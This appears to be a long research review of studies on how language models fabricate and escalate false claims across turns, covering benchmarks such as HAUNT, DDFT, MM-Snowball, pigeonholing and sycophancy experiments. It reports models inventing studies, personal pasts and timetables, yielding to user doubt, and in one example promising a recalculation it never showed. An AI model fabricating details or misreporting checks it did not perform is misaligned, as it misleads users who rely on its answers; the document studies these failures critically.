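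Every scene in the third step of HAUNT is supposed to be false, so a model that rejected everything a user said would get a perfect score. The Hitler test can detect such a model because some of its films do contain a reference. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only about 30% of the films that have one, while GPT-5 did so in about 89%. The precision figures from Dutta and colleagues imply that Claude also confirmed a reference in roughly 7% of the films without one, and GPT-5 in roughly 65%. The gap between the two groups of films is about 23 percentage points for Claude and 24 for GPT-5, so much of Claude's apparent resistance on this question was a general readiness to say no rather than knowledge of the films. That is still the better default for a user who half-remembers a scene, and when Claude did say yes, it was right more often than GPT-5 (37% of the time against 15%).

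The average across twelve models rose from 41% to 53% after the second message, but this may not mean that pressing the models made them more likely to agree. Dutta and colleagues count a film if the model agreed after either message, so the second figure can't be lower than the first, and a model that took back its answer when pressed would still count as having agreed. Some of the increase may also come simply from asking twice.

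Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o ended at 55.2% on the Hitler test, GPT-4.1 at 74.3% and GPT-5 at 67.9%. The subject also matters. In a small trial with 162 of the most cited research papers, the models resisted false statements well, probably because they had learned those papers thoroughly. The researcher writes in the Stuff article that it is unclear why some models resist better than others. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked every statement against the films, so some "false" scenes that the model accepts may be real.

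In HAUNT, a model writes lies on request, then sees them in a different conversation as the user's words. Nothing in the history of that second conversation commits the model to the lies, so HAUNT's claim that it turns a model's own lies against it is true only of where the lies came from.

### A fictional expert and a follow-up

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) came closer to testing whether fabrication escalates under follow-up questions. GPT-5.1 interviews the tested model about a textbook concept such as natural selection or Newton's second law. The first three turns ask for the main idea, a concrete example and a checkable detail such as a date. At turn 4, the interviewer mentions a plausible but fictional expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and asks the model to assess her view. Turn 5 tests how deeply a model that accepted the expert as real will commit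 to the fiction.

Baxi ran this experiment on nine models, using eight concepts and five levels of supporting text, from a full reference passage to none. Three language models scored each answer for accuracy and coherence from 0 to 1, with no human check. In 18% of conversations, accuracy at turn 4 fell below 0.5. So models often remained fairly accurate despite the fictional expert, at least on familiar subjects.

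Baxi's main claim, that the ability to reject fabrications is the critical bottleneck for robustness, is harder to accept. He combines the scores into a robustness index and finds that turn-4 accuracy correlates with it at −0.817 across the nine models. But higher is better on both measures, so the negative correlation means that models which handled the fictional expert more accurately tended to be less robust. The correlations for the other four turns are also negative.

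The index explains why:

index = (H × C) / (A + 1 − S)

H is the largest share of the reference text that Baxi could remove while accuracy stayed at 0.70 or above. C is overall coherence across those levels, and S is the average coherence of answers that were at least slightly accurate. A is the average accuracy of answers with low coherence. Because A is in the denominator, greater accuracy lowers the index. Baxi intends this as a penalty for a mismatch between accuracy and coherence, but the effect is perverse. GPT-5 scores

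(1.000 × 0.690) / (0.982 + 1 − 0.690) ≈ 0.53

If A fell from 0.982 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, GPT-5's index would rise to about 0.85 and its rank from seventh to third.

As one would expect from this, the ranking puts o4-mini first even though 14% of its answers were coherent but inaccurate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 last even though only 1.5% of its answers were. When Baxi recalculated the index without turn 4, the order of the models barely changed. This eases the worry that the correlation is circular, but the correlation is still negative.

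Turn 5 should have been the most interesting part, because it asks a model that has accepted a falsehood to continue. Across the nine models, accuracy at turn 5 correlates only weakly with the index (−0.167), and the correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67). The paper is also unclear about how many conversations reached turn 5. It describes the turn as part of every session in one place but gives it an 18% trigger rate in another. The stated total of 1,800 scored turns requires all 360 conversations to have had five turns. If only 18% had reached the fifth, the total would be about 1,505.

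More important, an accuracy score is the wrong measure of entrenchment. A model that only repeats that Professor Vance made an important contribution might score 0.2, and so might one that adds her university, her 1998 book and her quarrel with a colleague. Comparing the number of new invented details at turn 5 with the number after a question about a real expert would have come close to measuring the excess. The conversations may well contain the data for the first of those counts.

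### False premises about pictures

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. It created 4,992 six-turn dialogues about photographs and used 2,000 of them for testing. The first turn asks about something plainly visible, and the second asks about finer details such as colours and positions. The third assumes the photograph shows something that isn't there, for example by asking why a nonexistent animal is running. The fourth refers to the nonexistent thing as "it" or "they", and the fifth asks the model to reason from the false assumption. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again.

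| Accuracy (%) by turn | 1: object | 2: finer detail | 3: false premise | 4: "it" | 5: inference | 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 34 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 32 | 2 | <1 | <1 | 33 |

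All six models started at about the same level, but by turn 5 they were more than 60 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false premise about half the time at turn 3 but correctly answered only 11% of the questions that built on it. Scores for Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 hardly fell. The ability to describe a picture is evidently different from the ability to keep to that description when a user assumes otherwise.

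Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulating text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it, because accuracy recovers at turn 6. The recovery shows that most models could still use the image, but it doesn't show that the history caused the collapse, because the questions changed as well. The turn 5 question itself contains the false premise, while the turn 6 question points the model back to the photograph. Every model in the table except LLaVA is also more accurate at turn 6 than at turn 1, so the last question may be easier.

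To fix the problem, Jiang and colleagues developed a method that gives extra weight to the image and mixes in the model's prediction from only the image and the current question, without the history. If the history caused most of the errors, this should help a lot at turn 5, but it raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only from 3.15% to 3.50%. The small gain hints that the history was not the main cause, though the correction may have been too weak. The question still contains the premise when the history is removed, so a model that accepts the premise will fail either way.

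How to interpret these numbers also depends on whether the earlier answers in the conversation were the model's own or scripted. If the model has already refused a question, that refusal makes it easier to avoid inventing an answer to the next one, whereas after a scripted wrong answer it has to contradict a statement attributed to it in order to answer correctly.

### Invitations to share a past

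Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied fabrication that can be identified without fact-checking. A language model has no childhood, so any childhood it describes as its own is invented. Chen gave a reasoning model conversations in which a user shares a concrete experience and asks for something similar in return. The model invented a personal past on about 40% of turns. It claimed pets, a working-class upbringing with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

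A plain assistant prompt still produced such claims on 22% of turns, so role-play instructions can't account for all of them. Telling the model that it has no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, whereas an unrelated instruction of the same sort did not. The model was therefore able to avoid these claims. By contrast, no instruction will help a model remember an obscure sample size, though one might get it to abstain.

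Chen's first attempt found almost no invented autobiography. In those conversations, the user relied on the model for support but never invited it to reciprocate. The rate rose from near zero to about 40% when the user asked for something different, which is a good reason to quote any of these rates together with the questions that produced it.

The study reports this result for only one reasoning model, which it doesn't name. It counts turns that contain an invented past, so an invented pet in one reply and an invented mother in the next count as two fabrications, even though the second doesn't build on the first. It also doesn't follow up on the breakup to see whether the model adds a name, a city and a reason. The rate is best read as a measure of how often a friendly invitation produces a fabrication that later questions could escalate.

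### Harder questions, longer answers and earlier fabrications

HalluHard found that models' claims in law, research and medicine were unsupported more often in later answers than in earlier ones. If the rate rose from 40% in a model's first answers to 55% in its third, to use invented figures, the 15-point rise could have at least three sources, all of which change together as a conversation goes on.

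Later questions may be harder because people usually ask about the general point first and then about particulars, which training data cover less thoroughly. In MM-Snowball, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 68% to 39% between the first and second turns, when the questions moved from objects to finer details but before the dialogue reached its main false premise. Subject matter has a similar effect. A model that invents a sleep study because it knows little about sleep research is likely to get the next question about sleep research wrong too, even if someone deletes the invented study from the conversation history.

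The answers may also be longer. HalluHard samples at most five claims per answer, so extra length doesn't automatically raise its rate outside coding, but it can still raise the number of false claims a user reads. When Fan and colleagues increased Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, the unsupported share changed little, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims in the sample grew from 1,184 to 1,454, which raised the number of unsupported claims from about 547 to 651. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it went from no reasoning to high effort, but its unsupported share fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

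Any effect left after allowing for difficulty and length would depend on the earlier fabrication. To isolate it, a researcher could copy a conversation in which the model cited a nonexistent nap study and use a prefill to replace that study with a real, equally obscure one. The model would then get the same question in both versions, "How many people took part?", with a limit on the length of the answer. If the unsupported share were 55% after the invented study and 51% after the real one, only 4 of the 15 points would depend on the first answer having been false.

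A third copy could have the invented study in the user's message, with everything else unchanged. Comparing it with the first copy would show whether a model elaborates more on a fabrication in its own turn than on the same one in a user's. HalluHard has conversations of the first type and HAUNT has something like the third, but they cover different subjects, use different models and score different things, so the difference between their results would be meaningless.

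## Consistency pressure: how earlier answers pull later ones

When a model answers "How many people took part?", its input includes its own earlier sentence about Halvorsen and Reid. Consistency pressure is the pull of such earlier answers on later ones when nobody has asked the model to be consistent. It could explain the part of escalating fabrication that harder questions and longer answers can't, but several other effects look much like it in a transcript.

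Yielding occurs when the model moves towards what the user says or implies. If the user writes "It was a large study, wasn't it?" and the model answers "Yes, 640 people", the user's hint may have influenced the number more than the model's citation did.

Models also lose accuracy in conversation for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models travel questions, such as which train is the last to reach Cambridge before sunset. Each question appeared once on its own and once at the end of a scripted chat with a travel assistant. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated questions and much lower in the chat. Adding just a few turns of conversation to the isolated version lowered scores. The scripted turns contained no wrong answer to the final question, so the models had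 no mistake to be consistent with.

Standing by an earlier answer can also be sensible. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it works through a yes/no question carefully, and 60% of the time when it takes a quick second look. If the errors are independent, only the careful answer is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of all cases, and only the quick one is right in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. When the two disagree, the model should therefore keep its first answer, which will be right 73% of the time. Keeping the first answer is a bad policy when that answer was a guess and the model could do better by starting again.

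*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) proposes that a reliable model should give the same distribution of final answers whether the user supplies all the information at once or over several turns. The paper uses the term "self-anchored drift" for cases where the model guesses before it has all the information and that guess pulls its final answer away from the evidence.

### 9,677 and the snowball

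*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. In its opening example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it answered no.

They tested this with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, the question was whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. In the second, it was whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the question was whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Justifying a wrong answer to any of these questions requires a specific false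 claim, such as a made-up factorisation, senator or flight.

The questions are also difficult for models because a network does only a limited amount of calculation before each word. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that is too little to trace a route through a list of flights or test whether a large number is prime. Yet GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. The first word was therefore close to a guess, and the explanation followed it. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

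Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. In the conference version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, which identified 94%. They call the errors that a model could identify this way "snowballed" hallucinations.

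The design separates errors of ignorance from errors that depend on context. If GPT-4 can tell in a fresh session that 13 doesn't divide 9,677, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it claimed otherwise, and the wrong "No" just before the claim is an obvious suspect. (Whether this ability amounts to any kind of awareness is a separate question.)

Besides removing the wrong answer, however, the new session replaces an impossible task, finding a factor of a prime number, with an easy one, checking a proposed factor. Every extracted claim was also false, so the right answer was always "no", and a model that tended to say "no" would look good at catching its own mistakes. Including some true claims would have shown how much of the 67% and 87% came from that tendency.

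Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped a lot. GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered every senator question correctly and got at most about 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But when GPT-4 did make an error, it nearly always supported it with a claim that it could recognise as false. The 2024 version also tested questions that each combined three problems, and both models got more than half of these wrong even with the same instruction.

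Kartáč and colleagues found the same order of events in their travel chats with newer models. A user asked how often trains ran, and Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered "every 30 minutes", although the trains ran hourly. The model then listed departures every half hour from 19:16 to 23:16, inventing every second one. The real timetable was already in the conversation when it wrote this list.

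Other replies gave price breakdowns that did not match the quoted total. Cohere's Command A quoted £1,024 for a hotel stay and then itemised it as £750 + £365 + £73, which comes to £1,188. In another reply it quoted £780 and gave a breakdown that adds up to £840, without mentioning the difference. A strong pull towards consistency should have prevented that second mismatch. Kartáč and colleagues suggest only that the invented times were "possibly" there to justify the first answer, and they give examples but do not report how often this happened.

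The travel replies and the snowballed explanations each occur within a single answer, so they are not escalating fabrication as defined earlier. But they suggest how fabrication could escalate across turns, since the model's earlier messages are also part of its input.

### Wrong sums in the history

To test the effect across turns, a researcher has to change the earlier answers and keep everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task simple enough for small models. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

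The scoring compares each new total with the model's own previous total, so one wrong total doesn't automatically make all the later ones wrong. Suppose "chair" is worth 12 and "river" is worth −5. A model that wrongly reports 14 after "chair" and then 9 after "river" gets the second turn right, because it correctly subtracted 5 from 14.

Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes, which usually happen together. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by writing the model's past answers themselves, choosing the share of errors, and then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

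An invented example shows the logic:

| History before the scored turn | Accuracy at that turn |
|---|---|
| None (turn 1) | 98% |
| 99 turns, no errors | 90% |
| 99 turns, half of them wrong | 60% |

The conversations in the first two rows differ in length but contain no mistakes, so the 8-point drop between them comes from the added length. The conversations in the last two rows are the same length, so the 30-point drop comes from the errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

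They found both effects. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, and the largest open ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But greater size alone did not prevent self-conditioning, and even these models became steadily less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

In this task, switching on hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models kept accuracy at turn 100 stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may make it less likely to simply continue the text. Or the model may work out each turn more independently because the system drops the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting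 older turns from the history also helped a model without hidden reasoning, which fits the second explanation.

Starting over is easy with the running total, though, because the dictionary and the user's words are still in the conversation. A model can ignore its past answers and add everything up again. A model that has cited an invented study has nothing in the conversation to check it against, so without a search tool it can at best doubt whether the study exists.

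Models also often need the conversation history. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) used chains of questions whose answers had to stay within one period. Models answered the last question less accurately when the history held their own earlier answers than when it held correct ones, and the gap widened in longer chains. But when the history held only the questions, they lost track of the period. The comparison with correct answers isolates the influence of the models' own answers less well than the one with running totals, because a correct answer can supply information as well as remove a bad influence.

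### Wrong drafts that a model has been told to check

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden reasoning gave less protection. It gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, first with nothing else in the prompt and then with one or two wrong solutions. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20% when the wrong solutions were included, even though the models were told to check each one before writing a new solution.

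The table gives the results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Correct answers (%) | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
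| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The leading models' scores fell far less than those of the smaller open models. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's drop was 12 of 208 attempts, and its score on another competition rose slightly. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics because of the cost, so not all of the "11 models" in the headline figure were tested on the full range of tasks.

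One of the puzzles is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points, and the distance between two attempts is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer to that draft than the ones they wrote without it. They were reusing part of its structure even in new attempts at the problem.

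Accuracy still fell on most tests when the prompt explicitly warned that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. In these cases, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. Evidently, a model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. By the same reasoning, an invented study may continue to affect a model's answers after the model withdraws it, because the study is still in the conversation history.

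The results for reasoning models seem to conflict with those from the running totals, but the tasks use the earlier text differently. A model can keep a running total without consulting its old answers. Cheng and colleagues' instructions made the model read the wrong solution closely. A follow-up question about a fabricated study is more like the second case, because the model can't answer it without referring to the study.

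Much of contextual drag isn't strictly consistency pressure. The drafts came from three strong open models chosen for each test, and the prompt presented them as material to check, so most models had no earlier position of their own to defend. The exception is an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer. Its accuracy fell with each round, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised it.

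Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it classified a draft as wrong. With one wrong draft, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score on AIME 2025 rose by only about 2 points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts.

### The same mistake from the model or the user

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, came closer to separating consistency pressure from yielding. They put a wrong answer either in the model's earlier turns or in the user's message ("I think the correct answer is..."), and the user never corrected the answer. They call it pigeonholing when a bad context confines a model to a narrow set of answers.

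| Average over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claim in the model's turn | Claim in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |
| Fall in accuracy, coding | 36% | 45% |
| Reversed opinions on controversial claims | 28% | 18% |

The opinion test used 56 claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their employees. Without any planted opinion, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They moved further to agree with a statement planted in their own turn, which they had not written, than with one in the user's turn. This is good evidence that the pull of earlier answers isn't just deference to the user.

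In coding the order was reversed, and in spatial reasoning there was little difference. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because in the coding test the wrong answer appeared in five of the model's earlier turns but in only one of the user's messages. The user's single suggestion still did more damage, so for factual mistakes, yielding to the user may well have the stronger effect.

Repeating the planted answer strengthened the effect. Nam and colleagues used graduate-level science questions with four options to measure how often a model's wrong answers matched the planted one. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the share was 45% after two copies of the planted answer, 94% after five and 98% after ten. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance, so 45% is only modestly above chance, while 94% and 98% are far above it. The researchers picked the planted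 answers at random, so the model could repeat a mistake it was not already likely to make.

Correct or harmless answers had a similar effect. Asked the same everyday question 50 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave about 49 differently worded replies. With five copies of one earlier reply in the conversation history, it gave about eight. So the models were copying earlier text in general, including any mistakes.

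In these unusual conversations, the user repeatedly asks the same question and gets the same answer each time, so the most natural continuation is to give that answer again. Someone asking about the nap study would move on to a new question. Pigeonholing is therefore better evidence of how models repeat a fabrication than of how they add to it.

Nam and colleagues also trained models on conversations with planted mistakes, which raised accuracy when such mistakes were present by 43 to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. They caution that this did not necessarily help a model correct its own errors over successive attempts. A mistake can be planted in a conversation about a question the model can answer, but when a model makes its own mistake, that is often a sign that it can't answer the question.

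### The effect of a single Yes or No

The most recent and most tightly controlled experiment, *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), reduced the model's earlier answer to one word. The user asks a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", and a prefill supplies "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer. The user then asks another question about chess, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The user never expresses an opinion or asks for consistency. The two versions of the conversation differ only in the prefilled token, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

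Armstrong measures this difference in log-odds. The odds of Yes are its probability divided by the probability of No, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero when Yes and No are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. The coupling between two questions is then:

coupling = (log-odds of Yes to the second question after a forced first Yes) − (log-odds of Yes to the second question after a forced first No)

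This example uses invented numbers for chess and a model that always answers Yes or No. The first question in both rows is "Is chess a sport?"

| Second question | Chance of Yes after a forced Yes | Chance of Yes after a forced No | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is chess physically demanding? | 30% | 10% | ln(30/70) − ln(10/90) = −0.85 + 2.20 = 1.35 |
| Is chess mainly a hobby? | 60% | 80% | ln(60/40) − ln(80/20) = 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98 |

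In the first row, having called chess a sport multiplies the odds that the model will call it physically demanding by about 3.9. In the second row, it makes the model less likely to call chess "mainly a hobby". This negative coupling is still consistent, since people who regard chess as a sport may be less inclined to dismiss it as a hobby. The sign shows whether one Yes makes another more likely, which isn't always the same as whether the answers agree.

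Log-odds also reflect changes in probability that a user would never notice. A rise from 1% to 3% increases them about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, because each roughly triples the odds. In about two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong analysed by confidence, the model already gave its second answer a probability of at least 99%. The probability of Yes changed by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

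The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. There were six questions about each, and pairing them in every order gave 3,600 pairs. All the models were open because the next step required access to their activations.

#### The commitment direction

A model's activations at a given word and layer form a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded this point just after the forced Yes and just after the forced No. The arrow from the No point to the Yes point is the "commitment direction" for that question. The more closely the arrows for two questions aligned, the more positive their coupling tended to be (rank correlation 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model).

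Averaging the arrows over many questions gives a single shared direction. Armstrong then removed the information along it:

h′ = h − (h · g − m) g

Here h is the list of activations, g is the shared direction scaled to length 1, and h · g measures how far h lies along g. The average of h · g in ordinary text is m. Suppose h · g is 3 after Yes and −2 after No, and m is 0.5. The edit changes both values to 0.5 and leaves everything at right angles to g unchanged. Later calculations can then no longer use g to distinguish a first answer of Yes from a first answer of No.

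After this edit, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any of the 22 models. At 17%, the invented coupling of 1.35 between the first pair of chess questions would shrink to about 0.23. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models, the ones trained to act as assistants, left 75% to 106% of the coupling, so the result doesn't come from damaging the activations in general.

The edit leaves so little of the coupling for two reasons. First, the models represent a Yes about chess and a Yes about tomatoes in much the same way, so one direction can work for every topic. Second, Armstrong applied the edit to every word of the conversation and across a band of layers, because later words could otherwise pick up the information before the edit and carry it forward. Editing only the answer word, at one layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

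The name "commitment" may overstate what the direction represents. In three small models, the edit also reversed 22 to 40% of answers to questions with no earlier answer in the history, so the direction in those models must carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no. In most of the other models, the edit reversed at most 10% of such answers once Armstrong exempted the first token of the text, where many models have unusually large activations.

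A first Yes also didn't generally lead to a second. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100% across models, and it was below half in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced the instruction to answer as a member of the public in a survey with one to be a helpful assistant. The meaning of the questions hadn't changed, so logical consistency can't explain the reversal. Armstrong found in every model that the earlier answer influenced the later one, and that this influence depended largely on one direction, but whether it favoured agreement varied.

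#### From yes and no to a made-up study

Unlike Halvorsen and Reid, a Yes about chess introduces no names, dates or numbers that a later answer could develop. Most of the questions are matters of opinion, so the second answers to them can't be fabrications. Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the model produce them, and switched off hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Armstrong notes that answers a model generates itself, or gives on a scale, may have a different effect.

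The result also can't be assumed to hold for longer fabricated answers. To invent "64 undergraduates", a model has to use the fact that the study was about naps and had human participants. The model probably doesn't represent that information along the same direction as a bare Yes. A fair test would be to remove the direction after a model has cited a nonexistent study, ask for details and count the new unsupported claims. If removing the direction hardly changed the count, the mechanism behind short judgments would have little to do with escalating fabrication.

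### Why earlier answers have this pull

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to stay consistent with earlier answers from coherent text. In most documents, a sentence that introduces a study comes before sentences that describe it, and an author who calls a number composite goes on to name its factors. A network that predicts such text well will also continue a false statement as if it were true. Cheng and colleagues likewise trace contextual drag to pretraining on well-structured text, and they note that correct drafts greatly improve accuracy. On this view, building on earlier text is a useful tendency that leads to errors when that text is wrong.

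Armstrong's three base models, which had pretraining but no instruction tuning, all showed the coupling, and most pairs were positive in each model. So an earlier answer can influence a later one even without post-training. Coherence is only a tendency, though, and the contradictory hotel bills show that a model can contradict itself even within one short reply.

Learning from examples in the context is a related but distinct explanation. If a prompt contains several solved problems, a model picks up the pattern and applies it to the next one. A history full of wrong sums may likewise act as examples of doing the task badly. This explains why accuracy kept falling as Sinha and colleagues raised the share of errors, and why more copies of a wrong answer made Gemma-2-2B more likely to repeat it. It explains Zhang and colleagues' results less well, because one wrong "No" was enough to produce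 a false factorisation, with no pattern of errors to learn from.

The third candidate is post-training for a stable character. Developers want an assistant whose views and manner don't change between messages, and a model trained that way might treat statements in its own turn as positions to keep. The opinion test in *Pigeonholing* fits this explanation best, since the models followed their supposed earlier views more often than the user's. The coding results don't fit it, and neither does contextual drag, where drafts by other models were enough to cause errors.

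Armstrong's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models also points the other way. After instruction tuning, the shared direction had the opposite effect on more questions. Their share rose from 0% to 49% in Mistral-7B, from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. If this training had mainly taught the models to stand by their answers, one might expect a first Yes to lead to a second more often. But instruction tuning changes many things at once, and none of these experiments compared two models that differed only in how much their developers had rewarded a stable character.

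Coherent training text is the best supported of the three explanations, and learning from examples probably adds to the effect when errors pile up. The explanations lead to different predictions about the nap conversation. If coherence is the main cause, one invented study should be enough to produce an invented sample size. If models learn from examples, several earlier fabrications on unrelated topics, such as football or cookery, should also make an invented sample size more likely. If a stable character matters, the model should elaborate more on Halvorsen and Reid when the citation appears in its own turn than when the same sentence appears in the user's.

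## When questioning makes a model retract or change its story

Many models drop an answer when the user objects, whether or not it was right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged the answers of two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When it was wrong, they switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

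Changing an answer to fit the user's objection is a different failure from escalating fabrication, in which a model builds on its own false claim, usually while the user is asking for more. A model that changes its answer this way may be dropping a claim that was true.

Both can happen in one conversation. A model might say that 64 people took part in the nap study, then apologise and withdraw the study when the user asks "Are you sure?" If the user then writes "Fine, but what did they find?", the conversation history still contains both the study and the apology, and the model may well go back to describing results.

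A retraction is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gives 100 citations, 30 of them fabricated, and a user questions them all. If the model withdraws 60% of the fabricated ones and 40% of the real ones, it makes 18 + 28 = 46 retractions, and only 39% of those concern a fabrication. The user's suspicion should rise from 30% to 39%, which is not much for an apology. (Some developers train models to confess errors, which doesn't depend on the user expressing doubt.)

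A model can also announce a check without doing one. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply a rule 54 times and say whether the result was smaller or larger than 93.5. The true result is 87. The model got 93, so its answer of "smaller" was still correct. When the user expressed fairly confident doubt, the model promised to recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave 94, switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

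### When doubt helps and when it hurts

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, described repeated questioning with two probabilities. In each round, a right answer turns wrong with probability p and a wrong answer turns right with probability q. If both stay constant, accuracy eventually settles at

q / (p + q)

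regardless of where it started. With the Qwen model's rates from above, this is 12.5 / (41.8 + 12.5), or about 23%. Challenging every answer would lower accuracy if it started above 23% and raise it if it started below.

The older models that He and colleagues tested fit this picture fairly well. They followed each question with nine rounds of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On mathematical word problems, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% under "You are wrong". On a much harder test, its accuracy began at about 10% and rose by roughly two points. When the researchers simply repeated the question to Gemini 1.5 Flash, accuracy changed by less than three points, so the challenges caused most of the loss in accuracy.

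Expressing doubt may therefore help more on obscure subjects, where a model's first answers are often wrong. But these were multiple-choice questions, so there was always a right answer to switch to. A model that has cited a nonexistent study can only correct the error by withdrawing the citation.

### Seeing the first answer and hearing criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same experiment. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message told it that another language model had tried the question and how accurate that model was. The message either included the other model's answer or left it out. The researchers had made up the other model, so they could vary its advice freely.

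They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When it could see its answer and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, it never changed. The first choice came from the same model in both conditions, so this is good evidence of consistency pressure. (The researchers measured output probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether Armstrong's commitment direction carries the effect.)

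Opposing advice had too much influence compared with supporting advice. Bayes' rule gives the standard for comparison. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident in option B and the adviser is right 70% of the time:

- If the adviser picks B, confidence should rise to (0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 87.5%.
- If the adviser picks A, it should fall to (0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 56.25%.

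In log-odds, these are equal steps of 0.85 in opposite directions. Gemma's steps were not equal, because it overweighted advice that contradicted it.

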